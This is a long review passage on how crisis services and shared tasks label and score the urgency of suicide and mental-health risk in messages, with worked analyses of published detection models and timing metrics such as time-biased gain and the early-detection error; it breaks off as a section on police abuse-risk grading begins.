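Cerebral's training label doesn't distinguish levels of urgency. The published examples of a crisis include both "I have so many suicidal thoughts" and "I want to end it now". The same label covers a threat to kill someone, self-injury without any wish to die, and a disclosure of domestic violence, where the danger depends on another person's behaviour. A long message about old suicidal thoughts could easily have scored higher than a short one about being suicidal tonight.

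An ungraded label works as long as people can assess every flag immediately, so the lack of grading may have mattered little at Cerebral. There were about 25 flags a day and a specialist usually looked within a minute, so flagged patients rarely had to compete for attention, unlike the texters in Crisis Text Line's queue.

Talkspace, another telehealth company, had tried more detailed risk labels. In *Just in time crisis response*, Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues used therapy transcripts from 1,864 patients and had experts sort the risk into five levels: no risk, risk factors, suicidal thoughts, a method, and a plan. These levels separate a passing thought from a plan but don't show how soon a patient might act. The review *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* finds that many studies merge suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour, which can hide differences that matter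 to clinicians.

### The language models that followed

Swaminathan and colleagues suggested that large language models might reduce the false alarms. In an early comparison, *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction*, Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 information from patients of the telehealth company Brightside. They found that the model, which is now several generations old, was about as sensitive as clinicians but raised more false alarms.

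Companies have since added detectors to their own chatbots. Talkspace (2026) announced Tee, a language model that can identify possible suicide risk, violence, abuse and seven other mental health risks. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*, a flag goes to a clinician, who decides whether to intervene. The work is divided the same way at Cerebral.

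The closest successor with published results is Sona, a wellness chatbot. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 read the full transcript after each conversation, with summaries of earlier ones as background. If it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others, it sent an alert to clinicians on Slack. Because the model read the transcript only after the conversation ended, a user who kept talking for an hour could delay the alert.

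The team tested the detector on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 with current, active suicidal thoughts and did not flag 307 of the 309 safe ones. But the safe group excluded every conversation with weaker warning signs, so the test had no near-crisis examples like those that made Cerebral's labelled set difficult.

In July 2026 the researchers enrolled 650 adults, most of them employed and all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over about a month, 172 of them triggered 284 alerts, 50 from conversations and the rest from a questionnaire item about thoughts of death or self-harm. Clinicians first tried to contact people after an average of 11.5 minutes, but reached only 73 of the 172. The headline figure measures only the time to the first attempt, so it does not account for the 99 who never answered.

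Clinicians completed 71 assessments, including repeats, with the people they reached. They found no sign of suicide risk in 30 assessments, and recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but no current suicidal thoughts, in 40. One person reported current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. None of the 21 assessments that followed a conversation alert found current suicidal thoughts. Most alerts may therefore have concerned people who could safely wait, although those who didn't answer may have been in more danger than those who did.

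The person with concrete plans first triggered an alert through the questionnaire at the start of the study but didn't respond to calls, emails or texts. About a month later the same question triggered another alert, and this time the person replied by text. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and the police visited. The person denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital.

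## Labels of imminent suicide risk at the Israeli crisis line Sahar

Sahar is an Israeli crisis line whose volunteers chat online with anonymous people in distress, in Hebrew and Arabic. Cerebral's label put every kind of crisis into one group, but Sahar's records distinguish chats that involve only suicidal thoughts from those in which staff believed the person might attempt suicide within hours or days. Researchers can use these records to test whether software detects urgency among suicidal people.

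Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, using 3,309 chats from January 2019 to August 2023. All the chats involved suicide risk, and 312 (9.4%) were labeled imminent risk.

### How a chat gets the imminent label

Volunteers tag the subject of each chat during the chat, and a tag for suicidal thoughts puts it in the general-risk group. A volunteer who suspects immediate danger consults an on-call supervisor, who is a licensed mental health professional. If the two agree to escalate, they involve the police or the online child protection bureau at once, and the chat counts as imminent. A typical example is "I am on my way to the bridge now".

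The time limit for imminent risk is loosely defined. Levi-Belz and colleagues use "hours to days", while *CARE* (2026), which presents a system to support Sahar's counsellors, describes people who may act "at any moment".

To check the labels, three clinical psychologists read 600 chats without knowing how the volunteers had classified them. The sample had 200 non-suicidal chats, 200 general-risk chats and 200 imminent ones. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that guessing would produce:

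κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The volunteers had put a third of the sample in each category, so random guesses would match their labels a third of the time. The reported kappa of 0.731 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 82% of chats.

That agreement is respectable, but it covers two judgements: whether a chat is suicidal and whether it is urgent. The first is probably easier, so agreement on urgency alone may be lower. Even a low rate of disagreement matters in a large group. If the psychologists would have moved 5% of the 2,997 general-risk chats to the imminent group, about 150 urgent chats in the model's training data would have had the wrong label.

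### Signs that point towards and away from imminent risk

The team counted how often each chat used phrases from 38 categories, most of them drawn from theories of suicide and clinical questionnaires. A logistic regression then estimated an odds ratio for each category. A ratio above 1 means that chats with more phrases of that kind were more likely to be labeled imminent, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely.

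| More likely to be imminent | Odds ratio | Less likely to be imminent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific plan and intent | 1.77 | Absenteeism | 0.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.30 | Depressive symptoms | 0.81 |
| Tolerance of pain | 1.21 | Irritability | 0.82 |
| Rigid thinking | 1.19 | Sexual harassment | 0.82 |
| Loneliness | 1.16 | Emotional pain | 0.87 |
| Self-harm | 1.14 | Feeling like a burden | 0.88 |
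| Impulsivity | 1.08 | | |

For a chat with the average 9.4% chance of being labeled as imminent suicide risk, one extra unit of language about a plan and intent raises that chance to about 16%, while one extra unit about depressive symptoms lowers it to about 8%.

Everyone in the comparison was already suicidal, so the result doesn't mean that depression protects people from suicide. Depression may well have contributed to their becoming suicidal. Levi-Belz and colleagues suggest that people who write about depression, emotional pain or being a burden are often describing long-term suffering. Someone who has already started to act is more likely to write about what they are doing. A person who discloses sexual harassment may badly need help, but not necessarily right away.

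A distress detector would therefore tend to rank these chats in the wrong order. If one person mentions a plan once and another uses five phrases about depression and three about emotional pain, a detector that counts expressions of distress would score the second person much higher. If each phrase counts as one unit, the Sahar model would multiply the first person's odds of imminent risk by 1.8 and the second person's by about 0.24.

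The signs of general risk are also somewhat different. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, another analysis of crisis chats, lists hopelessness, self-harm, loneliness and a feeling of not belonging among the main signs. The table above includes self-harm and loneliness but not hopelessness.

The weaker results may be less certain than they look. Levi-Belz and colleagues repeated the imminent chats several times in the training data so that the model would see enough of them. If they also calculated the confidence intervals on that data, the intervals are too narrow. The interval for impulsivity only just excludes no effect, so a corrected one might include it.

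### Where the test scores came from

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 68.8%, its precision 46.7% and its recall 49.2%. It missed about half of the chats labeled as imminent risk, and just over half of its flags were wrong. Levi-Belz and colleagues call this performance moderate and advise caution. They don't say which chats the scores are based on, or whether the test data also contained repeated copies.

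If imminent chats made up 9.4% of the test data, the published precision and recall imply a specificity of about 94%. A detector that gave only yes-or-no answers would then have an AUC of about 72%, the average of its recall and specificity. Using scores to rank chats within the flagged and unflagged groups normally raises the AUC, but the published AUC is below 72%.

The figures would be consistent if at least about 17% of the test chats were imminent. They could also be averages over several tests. If the share was 17%, specificity was only about 88%, and precision on the original 3,309 chats would be about 31%. The share can hardly have been as high as half, because the model would then have flagged a larger share of the general-risk chats than of the imminent ones.

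Word counts are crude, so a more capable model might detect risk better. *Combining domain knowledge with large language models for predicting suicide risk* (Izmaylov, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage approach using language models trained on conversations from an Israeli counselling service. The first model identified suicidal conversations, and the second, trained only on those, looked for imminent risk. This approach detected imminent cases better than a single model that sorted all conversations into three groups.

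The published rates imply that the test set had only 23 imminent conversations. The two-stage system found nine. After the team rebalanced the training data and added altered copies of imminent conversations, the system found 14, with a precision of about 40%. It classified the nine it missed as general risk rather than non-suicidal. The system could recognise the subject of suicide but often misjudged the urgency. This gives some support for separate training on urgency, though the improvement was only five conversations.

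### What a decision to send help leaves out

An imminent label at Sahar means that two people decided to send help. It does not confirm that the person would otherwise have attempted suicide, whereas a registry in Copenhagen confirmed cardiac arrests. Two users in equal danger can get different labels.

Whether a counsellor calls emergency services depends partly on the person's willingness to accept help. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* (2024) requires American counsellors to request emergency services, with or without consent, when someone at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety. If two people have the same suicide plan but only one agrees to spend the night at a sister's house, a counsellor might send the police only to the other. A model trained on that decision would learn to classify the person who agreed as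 not urgent. Crisis Text Line's "active rescue" label has the same problem.

This gap could be large. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied 491 calls in which American helpers judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The helpers sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6% of calls and involved the caller in keeping themselves safe on 76.4%. Sahar may escalate more readily, which would make its gap smaller.

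Location can matter too, because a rescue team needs to know where to go. CBS News reported that 988 counsellors can't track a caller's exact location. *Challenges and recommendations for mental health providers during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how Chinese hotline staff had to get the location from callers in crisis, and notes that policies on tracing phones may differ between countries. If someone logs off without giving an address, the label may depend on whether the police can trace them.

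The label also depends on how cautious the counsellor is and what they ask. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* reports that 26% of surveyed telephone counsellors said they never asked concrete questions about suicide risk, or did so only if the caller raised the subject. Sahar's supervisors probably reduce such differences between volunteers, but they can't supervise a case that a volunteer doesn't bring to them.

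These problems affect the study's main finding. A specific plan was the strongest sign of imminent risk, but disclosing one also tends to trigger a call to the supervisor, so the model may have learned Sahar's procedure as well as something about danger. Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted the label, although such thoughts don't routinely trigger a rescue. The reply is reasonable, but the label is still based on what staff decided and doesn't show what the person later did.

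This label is right for some purposes. Sahar's volunteers often handle several chats at once, and software that learned when supervisors usually want to intervene could alert them to a chat that a busy volunteer had misread. Unlike a tag for the subject of suicide, the label is at least about urgency, but it is much weaker evidence that the police should visit someone whom staff considered safe. Unwanted visits also do wider harm. According to CBS News, a Pew survey found that about one in five American adults worried that using 988 could bring the police or a forced hospital stay.

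### When the label is wrong and the model is right

*Predicting imminent suicide risk* gives no breakdown of the model's errors. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) provides a better example of how to examine them. It used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text service in Utah. Counsellors had rated the conversations as low, moderate or high risk or as emergency referrals, and only 117 were emergency referrals. The researchers merged the top three levels into a "higher risk" group of 879, so the model was not trained to distinguish emergencies from the rest of that group.

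On average, the model found 62.0% of the higher-risk conversations, and 59.5% of its flags matched the counsellors' labels. Four reviewers then read the 65 test conversations where the model and the counsellor disagreed.

Of the 33 false alarms, 20 (60.6%) contained signs of suicidality. Some of those 20 flags may still have been wrong, because a person can discuss suicidal thoughts and be at low risk. The reviewers' ratings are more informative. According to the published table, they judged 13 of the 33 to be higher risk after all, though the paper's text implies about 20.

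There were also 32 misses. The person's original problem had been resolved by the end of 20 of them, and the reviewers rated 15 as lower risk, as the model had. Using the reviewers' ratings in the table changes the results considerably:

| | Counsellors' labels | Reviewers' labels for the disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | about 64% | about 80% |
| Positive predictive value | about 63% | about 78% |

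This review favours the model because the reviewers read only the conversations where it disagreed with the counsellor, so every label they changed turned one of the model's errors into a success. If they had also read a sample of the other conversations, they might have found cases that both the counsellor and the model had misjudged. Counsellors could also see whether someone had used the service before, which may explain some ratings that look wrong from a single transcript.

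Some of the misses may come from an unclear question, because counsellors had to give one rating for the whole conversation even though risk can change within it. Suppose someone is in serious danger at nine o'clock and safe by ten. The label should record the danger at nine if it is used to decide who needs an immediate answer, but the person's state at ten if it is used to decide who needs a call the next day. The SafeUT model seems to have responded to signs that a conversation had calmed down, which would help in deciding whom to call the next day but could make it worse at identifying who needs an immediate answer.

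### Labels based on the Columbia scale

Researchers can avoid relying on decisions to send help by asking experts to grade the conversation. Many use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, list its five levels of suicidal thinking:

1. A wish to be dead
2. Active but non-specific suicidal thoughts
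3. Thoughts that include a method
4. Thoughts with some intent to act
5. Thoughts with a specific plan and intent

The scale also covers behaviour, such as preparations and attempts.

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, applied the scale to 1,348 chats with krisenchat, a German helpline for young people. Three trained raters graded the chats separately, then resolved their disagreements. The researchers called the first two levels "suicidal ideation" and grouped methods, intent and attempts as "advanced suicidal engagement".

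| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 97% | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 71% | 65% |
| Advanced engagement | 69% | 72% |

As at Sahar, the model easily recognised that a chat was about suicide but had difficulty judging the level of risk. The published rates imply that it put nearly a third of the ideation chats in the advanced group.

The precision figures don't apply to the helpline's real traffic, because the researchers repeated chats from the smaller groups until all three were the same size in the test set. If ideation chats were four times as common as advanced ones, precision for the advanced group would fall from 69% to about 36%. Thomas and colleagues also recommend recalibrating the model before any clinical use, because its probabilities were unreliable.

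Expert grading removes the effects of location and police procedure, but the Columbia scale measures severity more than how soon someone may act. The advanced group can include both a teenager who has considered a method without choosing a date and one who intends to act tonight, and a service that sorted its queue by this label would give them the same priority.

A Chinese hotline used a label with an explicit time limit. Su, Jiang and colleagues' *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* (2025) classed callers as high risk if they had a plan and were carrying it out or preparing to act within 72 hours, or if they had attempted suicide in the past two weeks. The researchers could use only 164 of 525 suicide-related calls, after excluding those in which the counsellor hadn't asked enough or the caller's answers were unclear. Using such a precise label meant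 leaving ambiguous calls out of the test, though a working system would still have to judge them.

Ma and colleagues offer some evidence on whether detecting urgency requires its own training data. They used operators' Columbia ratings from Lebanon's national lifeline and counted a call as high risk if it was rated at any of the top three levels. Without extra training, Llama 3.3, a general language model, found 11 of 18 high-risk test calls from English translations. After training on 237 calls, it found 16, with six false alarms both times. The test was tiny and Llama 3.3 is no longer current, but a fairly small set of relevant labels seems to have helped.

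Those labels contained errors too. The ratings conflicted for 17 of 171 calls that had more than one record in the lifeline's database. Ma and colleagues emphasise that they never observed suicidal behaviour, so at best the model reproduces the operators' judgement.

### The dispute over predicting near-term risk

All these labels assume that somebody can judge who is close to an attempt. In 2017 Franklin and colleagues published a meta-analysis that casts doubt on this. They combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time.

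The main reply is that the average study in the meta-analysis followed people for nearly ten years. A history of depression may be a poor predictor of whether someone will attempt suicide within a decade, but that doesn't rule out useful signs in the hours before an attempt. Researchers who study acute warning signs look for changes close to an attempt, such as making preparations. They can compare the hours before a person's attempt with the same hours on the previous day, which controls for lasting traits such as a long history of depression.

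The best-developed account of this short period in the Sahar study is the suicide crisis syndrome, which combines a frantic feeling of being trapped with disturbed emotions, loss of control over one's thoughts, agitation and social withdrawal. Levi-Belz and colleagues cite research in which these signs predicted suicidal behaviour among psychiatric patients in the four to eight weeks after they left hospital better than personal history did. Eight weeks is still far longer than the single night that concerns a crisis line, though it is much closer than ten years.

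Levi-Belz and colleagues conclude that their results support the syndrome and the other theories they tested. This conclusion seems generous. Rigid thinking predicted the imminent-risk label, but emotional pain and irritability, which are also part of the syndrome, predicted its absence. Feeling trapped had only a small effect, with an odds ratio of 1.10 about 70% of the way through the chat. Results for the interpersonal theory of suicide were also mixed, since tolerance of pain predicted the label but feeling like a burden predicted its absence.

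Distinguishing between recognising an emergency and forecasting one resolves part of the dispute. A person who is on the way to a bridge has already begun to act, and a crisis line can respond without predicting who will attempt suicide next week. Franklin and colleagues' findings are a much stronger objection to software that claims to identify people who will act tomorrow but haven't said so. Sahar's label covers both, so a model's score for the whole imminent group doesn't show how well it handles either task.

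There is some evidence that forecasts of suicide risk are informative. Su and colleagues cite research showing that callers whom crisis lines rated as high risk were more likely to engage in suicidal behaviour later. Levi-Belz and colleagues cite a model that used patients' messages to predict suicide-related events within 30 days about as accurately as widely used assessment tools. But those tools are not very accurate. A 2015 Swedish review, which Ma and colleagues cite, found no suicide risk questionnaire accurate enough to use alone.

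Better evidence would require following people after they contact a service. Health systems can sometimes do this through medical records. Anonymous crisis lines usually can't, although some could ask for consent to a follow-up call. Even then, people who agree and answer may differ from those who don't, and counsellors would still have to intervene when they saw danger.

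## Forum triage tasks and scores that count time

Someone who posts on a support forum at midnight may wait until morning for a moderator to log on, and by then there may be dozens of new posts. ReachOut, an Australian non-profit, runs such a forum for people aged 14 to 25. In 2016 researchers at the University of Sydney used its posts for a shared task, a competition in which every team trains software on the same labelled data and the organisers score the results on a separate test set.

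### Four labels for how soon to answer

Milne, Pink and colleagues (2016), in *CLPsych 2016 Shared Task*, released 65,024 posts from July 2012 to June 2015. Three of the researchers labelled 1,227 of them, guided by ReachOut's own triage criteria:

| Label | What a moderator should do | Training posts | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Answer before all others, because someone is at imminent risk of harm | 39 | 1 |
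| Red | Answer as soon as possible | 110 | 27 |
| Amber | Answer at some point | 249 | 47 |
| Green | Leave it to other forum members | 549 | 166 |

The paper gives the size of the test set as 280, but these counts add up to 241.

The labels are closer to measuring urgency than Crisis Text Line's "Suicide" tag or Cerebral's single crisis label, although none of them specifies a limit in hours. They don't always measure danger to the author. Under the labellers' flowchart, a post is red if its author is in acute distress or is angry with ReachOut or another member. A moderator may need to step into a quarrel quickly even when nobody is at risk. The terminology also confuses urgency with severity. Milne and colleagues call the four levels "severity labels", and a later paper on the same data, *Triaging Content Severity in Online Mental Health Forums* (2017), uses the same word.

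The three labellers worked separately on 977 posts and reached a kappa of 0.706, close to the 0.731 at Sahar. They then settled their disagreements in person.

### The only crisis post in the test

Fifteen teams entered. Their official score was the average of three F-scores, for crisis, red and amber, where

F = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The average excludes the F-score for green, so a team couldn't do well just by recognising harmless posts. Three teams tied for first with 0.42, compared with 0.31 for a simple baseline.

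All 15 teams missed the one crisis post in the test set and so scored zero for that label. For one of the winners, the calculation was

(0 + 0.65 + 0.61) / 3 = 0.42

Finding that one post without any false crisis alarms would have raised the score by 0.33, to 0.75. By comparison, the winners scored 0.08 higher than the median team.

Crisis posts were hard to learn to recognise because the training set had only 39 of them. Testing was even harder, because the organisers split the data by date and this left only one crisis post in the test set. Splitting by date is realistic, since a working system always has to judge posts written after the ones it learned from, but software that recognised half of all crisis posts would fail a one-post test half the time. To test the most urgent class properly, organisers would have to search for more cases, as Cerebral's team did for its training set.

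Milne and colleagues also merged crisis and red into one "urgent" group of 28 test posts, which gives a steadier result. The best F-score for this group was 0.69. For the easier question of whether a post needed a moderator at all, the best score was 0.87, and *Helping or Hurting?* (2018) later reported 0.93 on the same test set. As at Sahar, the software was better at detecting trouble than at classifying how soon someone should respond. One of the winning teams trained on the flowchart's 12 detailed outcomes instead of the four labels. This substantially improved sensitivity for red posts and precision for amber ones, which is some evidence that more detailed urgency labels help in training.

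The researchers added an early version of their triage software to the moderators' tools and reported that it was already helping moderators respond quickly. An F-score doesn't measure how much sooner anyone got an answer.

### Equal accuracy, unequal waits

Sensitivity, precision and F-scores depend only on counts of right and wrong labels. A system that puts the most urgent post first therefore gets the same score as one that puts it last, as long as both flag the same posts.

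Suppose that five posts on a forum are urgent and the software flags ten posts, four of them urgent. Its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 40%. A moderator works down the ten flagged posts and spends ten minutes on each. Time-biased gain, a score from research on search engines, gives each useful find a credit that halves after a set time:

gain = sum of 2^(−t/h) over the urgent posts found

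where t is the time until the moderator reaches the post and h is the half-life. Here are four possible orders:

| Places of the four urgent posts | Gain, half-life 30 minutes | Gain, half-life 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.92 | 1.88 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| 1, 8, 9, 10 | 1.48 | 1.01 |

Sensitivity and precision are identical in every row. With a half-life of 30 minutes, putting the urgent posts last instead of first cuts the gain to a quarter, because each waits an hour longer, or two half-lives.

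This simple version gives every urgent post the same credit, so swapping a crisis post in first place with a red post in fourth would not change the score. If the crisis post earned five times the credit, the top row would score 6.92 with the crisis post first and 4.92 with it fourth.

### Ranking people and then their posts

Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020), in *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment*, applied time-biased gain to a clinician who works down a list of Reddit users and looks for those at risk of suicide. Their version is

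TBG = sum over k of g(k) × 2^(−T(k)/h)

where T(k) is the expected time to reach the kth person. The credit g(k) is the chance that the clinician opens that person's posts and recognises the risk, and it is zero for anyone not at risk. False alarms lower the score by taking up time, since everyone further down the list waits while the clinician reads them.

Reading can take a long time. One person at severe risk had written 1,326 posts, and the experts who assessed the risk had picked out only two as strong evidence. Shing and colleagues therefore added a second level, hierarchical time-biased gain, which also scores the order of each person's posts. It assumes that the clinician stops reading at the first convincing post:

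reading time = 7.8 + 0.018 × sum over posts of (words in the post × chance that no earlier post was convincing)

The score is measured in seconds. For someone with 100 posts of 100 words each, reading everything takes 188 seconds, but if a fully convincing post comes first, the assessment takes 9.6 seconds. The best order ranks posts by their chance of convincing the reader divided by their length in words, from highest to lowest. A person counts as missed if none of their first 50 posts is relevant.

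The team tested this on 242 people, of whom experts had judged 42 to be at severe risk, a level defined by the danger of an attempt in the near future. With a half-life of three hours, their neural network scored 9.98 when the clinician read each person's oldest posts first and 12.17 with the newest first. Letting the network choose the order raised the score to 12.49. A simpler model with the newest posts first scored 11.70. The score is measured in people found, so the network's best result beat the simpler model by a little less than one person. Reading the newest posts first instead of the oldest added more than two people to the network's score without changing how it ranked people.

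### Where the half-life comes from

Shing and colleagues tried half-lives of one, three and six hours, but nobody measured these values. The half-life, h, is the time by which half of all clinicians would have stopped reading, so it describes the clinician's working day rather than how fast a person's danger grows. For cardiac arrest, the common estimate that survival falls by 10% a minute implies a half-life of about six and a half minutes, but there is no comparable figure for a suicidal post. The choice of half-life can also change which order scores higher. In the table of four orders, places 3 to 6 score higher than places 1, 8, 9 and 10 with a half-life of 30 minutes, but lower with a half-life of ten minutes.

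One reply is to report scores at several half-lives. Shing and colleagues compared nine combinations of models and reading orders, and the ranking was the same at all three half-lives. But with the newest posts first, the network's lead over the simpler model shrank from 1.64 people at a half-life of one hour to 0.44 at six hours.

Another reply is to observe real users, which Clarke (2013), in *Time-Biased Gain*, presents as a strength of the measure. But Shing and colleagues took their settings from a study of people searching for documents. At 0.018 seconds a word, the simulated clinician reads more than 3,300 words a minute, which is plausible for skimming but not for judging whether someone may attempt suicide. The clinician also opens only 64% of the relevant cases and recognises 77% of those, or 49% overall, so even a perfect ranking scored about 20 when 42 people were at severe risk.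 The team planned to replace these settings with values from its own user studies.

### The early-detection error

eRisk, a yearly series of shared tasks that began in 2017, poses a different problem. The software reads each user's posts in order and decides, as it goes, whether to raise an alarm about that person. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, set out the costs behind its main score, the early risk detection error:

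| Outcome for a user | Cost |
|---|---|
| At risk, no alarm | 1 |
| At risk, alarm after k posts | 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k−o)) |
| Not at risk, alarm | about 0.13 |
| Not at risk, no alarm | 0 |

The error is the average penalty over all users, so lower is better. The 0.13 was the share of depressed users in the 2017 test set, 52 of 401. With that value, a missed person counts as much as nearly eight false alarms, compared with 20 at Cerebral.

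The organisers choose o, usually 5 or 50, and it works almost like a deadline. With o = 50, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.007 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55.

The error can differ between systems that are almost equally accurate. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021) describes a task on gambling addiction in which one run by the team RELAI had a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 10.8%, while a run by the team BLUE had 99.4% and 10.7%. With o = 5, RELAI's error was 0.057 and BLUE's was 0.067, mainly because BLUE found some of the gamblers later.

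Which entry scores best can also depend on the deadline, o. With o = 5, the best entry in 2021 raised an alarm for about half of all users, and only 13.8% of its alarms were right. With o = 50, the best entry read a median of 11 posts before raising an alarm, and 58.6% of its alarms were right.

### People found too late

The score penalises a late alarm as much as no alarm, so a system that misses most depressed users can score almost as well as a perfect one. In 2017 the organisers released each user's posts in ten equal parts, and Trotzek and colleagues calculated that a perfect system that answered after the first part would still have an error of 10.60% with o = 5. A system that found only 18 of the 52 depressed users would have 10.61%, because the other 34 had written so much in the first part that even the earliest possible alarm came after the deadline.

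Trotzek and colleagues proposed counting the percentage of a user's posts instead of the number. Parapar and colleagues object that a working system can't know how many posts someone will eventually write. Since 2019 eRisk has released posts one at a time and has also used a measure from Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018), in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*. It multiplies the F-score by a speed factor:

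speed = 1 − median of [2/(1 + e^(−0.0078(k−1))) − 1]

The median covers only people the system correctly flagged. The penalty grows gradually, from 0 after one post to 0.19 after 50 and 0.5 after about 142.

But a median can hide long delays for some people. If software flags five people at their first post and four at their 300th, its speed score is still a perfect 1 because the median is one post. The RELAI and BLUE runs had medians of one and two posts, and their latency-weighted F-scores were almost the same, at 0.194 and 0.192. If BLUE had flagged everyone at the second post instead of the first, its error would have been only about 0.002 higher than RELAI's. The actual gap was 0.010, so BLUE must have flagged some people much later than its median suggests.

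A 2026 entry shows what can happen when a builder trains software to minimise the early-detection error. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, used a classifier that updates a user's probability of depression after each discussion thread. A small network then decides when to raise the alarm, using the current probability, its latest change, its highest value so far, and the number of threads and words read. It must be confident three times in a row. Chiu compared this with fixed and falling thresholds on 179 users, 20 of them depressed:

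| | Fixed threshold | Learned timing | Falling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed users flagged before about thread 50 | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Flagged later | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Never flagged | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| False alarms | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Median thread at alarm | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Error (o = 50) | 0.0274 | 0.0267 | 0.0526 |

Chiu doesn't report how many people each method flagged late, but those numbers can be worked out from the published errors if the penalty for a false alarm was 0.11, the share of depressed users in this set. The learned timing method had the lowest error, but in effect it replaced three late alarms with three misses and avoided one false alarm. A moderator would surely prefer the late alarms to the misses. On the official test of 523 users, the learned method found 66% of the depressed users and the fixed threshold found 71%. A third of the falling threshold's correct alarms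 came after the deadline, even though its median of 14 looks quick.

### Posts and hours

Counting posts is also a poor substitute for counting hours. The self-harm users in eRisk's 2021 test wrote about one post a day on average, so 50 posts took about 50 days. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the depressed users in that year's task took part in about 398 threads over 1,695 days, so 50 threads took roughly seven months. Someone might write 20 posts in one night and then nothing for three weeks, so waiting for the twentieth post would take a few hours and waiting for one more would take another three weeks.

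The count also starts at the first post in the collected record, which may not be near the start of the illness. The organisers of the 2017 task identified depressed users from posts that mentioned a diagnosis, and some of them may have been ill for years. "Early" therefore means that the software needed little text, which is useful to know but doesn't measure how soon someone needs help.

Trotzek and colleagues found that the date of a user's last post was enough to identify depressed users in the 2017 data with an F-score of 0.78, because the organisers had gathered the comparison group from people who had posted recently. The researchers discarded the timestamps so that their models couldn't use this difference.

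Some later work comes closer to detecting urgency by tracking when a person's condition changes. Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*, asked teams to find "moments of change" in a person's posts and scored the answers with timing-sensitive measures. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a task in which every user was already at some risk, so the useful question was when someone crossed a critical threshold. It suggests giving each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour.

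*Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark of simulated cognitive decline, counts the days from the onset of a risk state to its first detection. It compares systems at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so that no system can score well on speed by flagging nearly everyone. The simulation supplies the date of onset, which is much harder to establish for a real person in distress.

### Time scores in 2025 and 2026

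eRisk still scores time. Its 2025 early-detection task measured both accuracy and the number of writings a system needed, although a separate task on ranking sentences by symptom had no time score. The 2026 task used the early-detection error with o = 50 and the latency-weighted F-score. Its false-alarm cost, 0.1296, appears to be the 2017 ratio carried over.

However, speed now makes little difference to the teams' scores. Chiu lists the best runs of ten teams that completed the 2026 test, and their median alarms came after 2 to 14 of the 500 threads. All had speed factors of at least 0.95, so their latency-weighted scores were close to their ordinary F-scores. The leading team scored 0.81 with the latency weighting and 0.83 without it.

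Systems differed more in how they ranked users. eRisk also has each system score users' risk after every thread, and checks whether the users truly at risk are near the top. After 500 threads, eight of the ten teams scored between 0.79 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The other two scored 0.23, although their F-scores of 0.78 and 0.76 were among the better ones. A moderator working down either of those two lists would have reached many at-risk users late.

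## Disclosures of abuse and risk assessment at Greater Manchester Police

When someone discloses abuse, the danger usually comes from another person. A counsellor can ask a suicidal texter what they plan to do tonight, but a woman hiding from her partner may not know what he plans. Abuse that has gone on for years may become life-threatening in the ten minutes it takes him to drive home. He may also read her messages. The *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), from NCVPP, the national police centre for these crimes, warns that technology gives abusers new ways to control their victims and that many victims never report to the police.

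In 2009, most British police forces adopted the same checklist for grading the danger to abuse victims, so researchers can compare officers' grades with what happened to the victims afterwards. Greater Manchester Police supplied one of the largest sets of records. These victims spoke to officers rather than typing to software, but the officers also had to decide who was in danger and how soon.

### How officers grade the danger

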